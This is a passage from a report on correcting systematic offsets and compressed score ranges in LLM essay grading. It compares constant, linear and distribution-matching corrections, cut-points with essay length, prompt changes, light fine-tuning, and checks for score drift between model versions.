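To see what the constant and the two kinds of rescaling do, suppose human marks average 64 with a standard deviation of 10, machine marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and the correlation between them is 0.5.

| Correction | A machine mark of 68 becomes | RMSE | QWK |
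|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 10.0 | 0.44 |
| Constant | 72 | 9.2 | 0.49 |
| Least-squares line | 69 | 8.7 | 0.40 |
| Matched mean and spread | 74 | 10.0 | 0.50 |

Rescaling the machine's scores to match the human spread gives the highest QWK, but the typical error is as large as with no correction. Fitting a least-squares line gives the smallest error but the lowest QWK. Once the average difference between machine and human scores is removed, QWK is highest when the two spreads are equal. Squared error is lowest when the machine's spread is r times the human spread, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, so no correction can optimize both measures unless that correlation is perfect.

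### Smaller errors on the Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli tested three of these corrections on the twelve models that scored the Brazilian practice essays. In each of 200 trials, Sunkavalli drew a random calibration sample and measured the errors on 400 other essays. The table gives the average RMSE, on the scale from 0 to 1,000, for calibration samples of 100 essays.

| Correction | RMSE, points |
|---|---|
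| None | 191 |
| Constant | 160 |
| Linear rescaling | 154 |
| Matched distributions | 178 |

Sunkavalli calls the linear method "linear equating", which usually means matching the mean and spread, but the result looks like a least-squares line. With a human standard deviation of about 180 points and an average correlation of about 0.515, the RMSE should be 154 for a least-squares line and about 177 for matching the mean and spread.

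The same calculation explains why matching the distributions gave a poor result. With a correlation this low, one would expect an RMSE of 177 from restoring the full spread of the human scores, even with an unlimited sample. Sunkavalli instead attributes the result to overfitting, meaning that the method copied chance features of the small sample.

Small samples did almost as well as large ones. With a constant correction, the RMSE was 167 points with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A constant estimated from n essays gives an RMSE of about σ × √(1 + 1/n), where σ is the RMSE with a perfectly estimated constant. A σ of 159 points reproduces all three figures.

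These figures make a sample of 10 look better than it is. The constant has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 159/√n, which is 99 points with 10 essays and 31 with 100. An error in the constant barely changes the RMSE, but it shifts every student's score in the same direction. Keeping the margin of error within the usual limit of 0.15 standard deviations, or 27 points, would take about 130 essays.

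### Who passes and who fails

Sunkavalli also applied a hypothetical pass mark of 600 points to Nova Lite, which had scored the essays 148 points too low on average. A wrongful fail is an essay that passes by the human score but fails by the machine's, and a wrongful pass is the reverse. The percentages are shares of all essays.

| Correction | Wrongful fails | Wrongful passes | All wrong decisions |
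|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Constant | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear rescaling | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Matched distributions | 14% | 14% | 28% |

Adding the constant prevented most of the wrongful fails, but it also passed many essays that people would have failed. More than half of the essays passed under human scoring, so the human average was probably above the pass mark of 600. Nova Lite's scores were only about half as spread out as the human ones, so raising them to that average put many weak essays above the pass mark.

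Linear rescaling made no difference here because the spread of Nova Lite's scores was already close to what a least-squares line would give. Matching the distributions produces the same number of passes as human scoring, so the numbers of wrongful passes and wrongful fails must be equal. Their total was slightly higher.

Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions on its own, even after calibration. But the 26% overstates how much of the error comes from the models, because the practice sites' marks also contain a lot of error. A second human rater's scores for the American essays could serve as a check, but Sunkavalli reports only uncorrected pass-or-fail decisions for those essays.

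### Restoring the spread of British marks

Corsi and colleagues fitted corrections to 153 of the psychology assignments and tested them on the other 608. A constant correction improved scores most for Claude Opus 4.6, the harshest of the three models.

| Correction to Claude's marks | QWK | Average error, marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 7.39 |
| Constant (+3.9 marks) | 0.459 | 6.71 |
| Matched mean and spread | 0.491 | 7.58 |

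A constant correction also reduced GPT-5.4's average error by about 0.4 marks. It had no reliable effect on the error of Gemini 3 Flash, which had the smallest offset before correction.

Matching the spread raised Claude's QWK further but made its average error larger than with no correction. This conflict was stronger for the weighted average of the three models' marks, where matching the spread raised QWK by 0.043 and average error by 1.15 marks compared with correcting by a constant alone. At Cambridge, the correction multiplied differences between these weighted averages by 2.11. Two assignments whose weighted averages were five marks apart ended up more than ten apart, whether or not the original difference was justified.

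A university that judged the corrections by QWK alone would therefore choose the one that moves the typical student's mark further from the human mark. Stretching lets strong work reach a First, but some of the new Firsts will go to the wrong students.

Only 27 of the 153 assignments in the calibration sample came from Cambridge, and by chance they included none of the five Cambridge assignments that people had given a Third. The correction for Cambridge was therefore made without data on how the models mark the weakest work there. A school could avoid this by sampling some essays from each part of the machine's range of scores.

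### Cut-points and essay length

Rangel and Davalos used cut-points on the 1,000 American school essays. They combined the average score from the three best open-weight models (m) with the natural logarithm of the essay's word count (ℓ):

s = β₀ + β₁m + β₂ℓ

The procedure fits the three coefficients by least squares on the calibration sample. It first sets the cut-points so that the share of essays in each grade matches the human share, then moves them one at a time to get the highest QWK on the sample.

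In one run with 100 human-scored essays, the formula was s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39ℓ, with cut-points at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. All three models gave a 3 to one essay of 610 words. The logarithm of 610 is about 6.41, so

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × 3 + 1.39 × 6.41 ≈ 3.71

(The paper gives 3.68, presumably from unrounded coefficients.) The value exceeds three cut-points, so the corrected score is 1 + 3 = 4. People gave the essay a 5, so the correction removed half the error.

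The table shows the average QWK on essays outside the calibration sample, over 40 random splits.

| Method | 25 human-scored essays | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three-model average with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Essay length alone with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three-model average and length with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

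(The uncorrected figure changes because the calibration sample determines which model counts as the best.)

With 100 essays, combining the models with length gave a QWK of 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 between two people. It also gave scores at the ends of the scale. It gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that people scored 5 or 6, up from 9% with the best uncorrected model. Errors of two or more points fell from about 7% of essays to 3%.

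Cut-points barely improved a single model's scoring, and with 25 or 100 essays they made it worse. When a model gives only whole-number scores, there are few places to put a cut-point. If it gives a 3 to some essays that deserve a 2 and some that deserve a 4, no cut-point can separate them.

Most of the improvement came from length. Adding it to the three-model average raised QWK from 0.621 to 0.758, and length alone did better than the models alone. But word count is not in the rubric. In the worked example, doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to s, as much as a rise of 1.7 points in the models' average score. An essay that all three models scored 3 would get a corrected score of 2 at 250 words, 3 at 400, 4 at 600 and 5 at 800, so a student who learned this could gain a point by padding.

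Rangel and Davalos acknowledge that including length partly copies the raters' habits, which raises QWK. They advise against using length in decisions that matter to students, and suggest publishing the length-only result to show how much of a system's agreement with raters goes beyond what length alone achieves.

The link between length and score also changes between topics. When the researchers fitted the combined method to six topics and tested it on the seventh, the average QWK was still 0.74, but on the essays about car-free cities it was 0.63, lower than the best uncorrected model's 0.70.

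### Correcting the grader through its prompt

Another approach is to put information about the human scale into the prompt. Corsi and colleagues told the models what share of work usually gets each grade. For Nottingham, the prompt listed about 9% Firsts, 50% upper seconds, 38% lower seconds and 3% Thirds. This reduced the average error by 0.46 marks for Claude and 0.48 for Gemini. GPT-5.4's marks were already too low, and the added information lowered them by another 0.9 on average without making them more accurate.

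The researchers then added a warning that language models tend to compress marks into a narrow range, with an instruction to use the full range where the evidence justified it. No model improved, and Claude's average error rose by 0.21 marks. Both Claude and GPT-5.4 became slightly harsher.

Prompts of this kind are limited because each assignment went to the model in a separate request. A prompt could include the fact that 9% of students get a First, but the model had no record of how many Firsts it had already given. The prompts that Corsi and colleagues chose for their main test all included the grade shares, and GPT-5.4's also included the warning. The three models still graded 1.5 to 3.6 marks too low on average.

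Scored examples show the model what work at each level looks like. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, tested GPT-5.1 on 450 ASAP 2.0 essays with the rubric alone and with 12 examples, two for each score. The examples raised QWK from 0.566 to 0.717. Most of the gain was on better essays. The share of 4s scored correctly rose from 43% to 61%, and the number of correct 5s rose from 2 to 8 out of 26. Accuracy on 2s and 3s fell slightly. Even with examples, the model often gave a 3 or 4 to essays that people had scored 5 or 6.

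Examples can also correct the level of the marks without improving the ranking of the essays. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked 55 physics essays too low without examples. Scored examples brought the marks much closer to the human distribution, but the rank correlations with human marks stayed between −0.02 and 0.11. With correlations this close to zero, giving every essay the average human mark would produce a smaller squared error than using the models' marks.

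Examples may even make the offset larger, as they seem to have done for GPT-3.5 on American essays. Corsi and colleagues left examples out of their study partly because earlier research had found that reordering the same examples could lower a model's accuracy from near its best to near chance.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on scored essays. In a lighter version, developers train only a small set of added weights. In this report, the result counts as a trained scorer built on a language model, not as an LLM grader.

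*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* describes a test of this with Google's Gemma 3. The model was trained on 480 TOEFL essays on two questions, with the human score for each essay but no explanation of the score. It then scored 12,100 essays on eight other questions. The public scores for these essays give only a low, medium or high band, so the model's scores were converted to the same bands. The model's band matched the public one for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.702, and results were similar on all eight questions.

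The published counts show that the average offset almost disappeared. The model placed 1,285 essays in a higher band than people did and 1,402 in a lower one, an average offset of about −0.01 if each band counts as one point. It still compressed the scores toward the middle, placing 42% of the low essays in a higher band than people did and 27% of the high ones in a lower band.

The offset can differ between groups even when it is near zero overall. Within each band, writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Among essays that people had placed in the low band, the model moved up 52% of the European group's essays, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

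The European writers may have deserved their higher scores if they were nearer the top of each band, but the public data are too coarse to check. If the gap is bias, adding the same constant to everyone's score can't remove it. The number of training essays from each language doesn't explain the gap, because Korean and Spanish had almost equal numbers, yet the model scored Korean speakers relatively low and Spanish speakers relatively high.

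### Detecting an offset and keeping the correction up to date

A large offset can be detected with few human-scored essays. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many it took before the 95% interval for a model's offset excluded zero, starting with five and adding five at a time.

| Collection | Median | Largest number needed |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 10 | 1,460 |
| ELLIPSE | 5 | 85 |
| DREsS | 5 | 650, and not detected in 2 of 60 cases |

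The number depends on the size of the offset and on how much the differences between machine and human scores vary from essay to essay. If those differences have a standard deviation of s, the sample needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × s / offset)²

With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had an offset of −0.39 on ASAP 2.0, and the published figures imply an s of about 0.8. The formula gives 16 essays to detect the offset, and Kucia and colleagues needed 20. With the full rubric, the offset was only −0.05, which is so small that it hardly needs correcting. To detect it, they needed 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

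The smallest of these numbers are optimistic, because intervals based on five essays tend to be too narrow and checking after every five essays makes a chance finding more likely. Detecting an offset also takes fewer essays than measuring it precisely. With an s of 0.8, five essays could be enough to detect that a model is a full point too harsh, but the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating and correcting offsets before trying large-scale fine-tuning, though they did not test the correction.

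Any correction applies only to the version of the model that produced the scores. Sunkavalli proposes keeping a fixed set of essays, scoring them with the old and new versions, and testing whether the average difference is zero. This needs no human scores. With 20 essays, the test would detect four of the five version changes in the Brazilian test at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm about 5% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, needed about 100 essays.

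Such a small sample is enough because the two model versions score the same essays. The differences between two versions' scores had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, whereas machine and human scores differed by about 160 points even without the offset. Monitoring QWK instead is less efficient and requires human scores. With 20 essays, it would detect the 133-point change between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 only 77% of the time, and it wouldn't show whether the new version was harsher.

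If a school switched between those two versions of Sonnet without a new correction, its students' average score would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, with no change in their writing. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials. The school should also store the old version's scores, because a provider can withdraw a model, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the study.

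A fixed set of essays can't reveal a change in the students or in the human standard. If a new class writes better, or teachers become stricter, the model will give the old essays the same scores as before, but its offset on the new essays will change. Detecting this change requires people to score some of the new essays.
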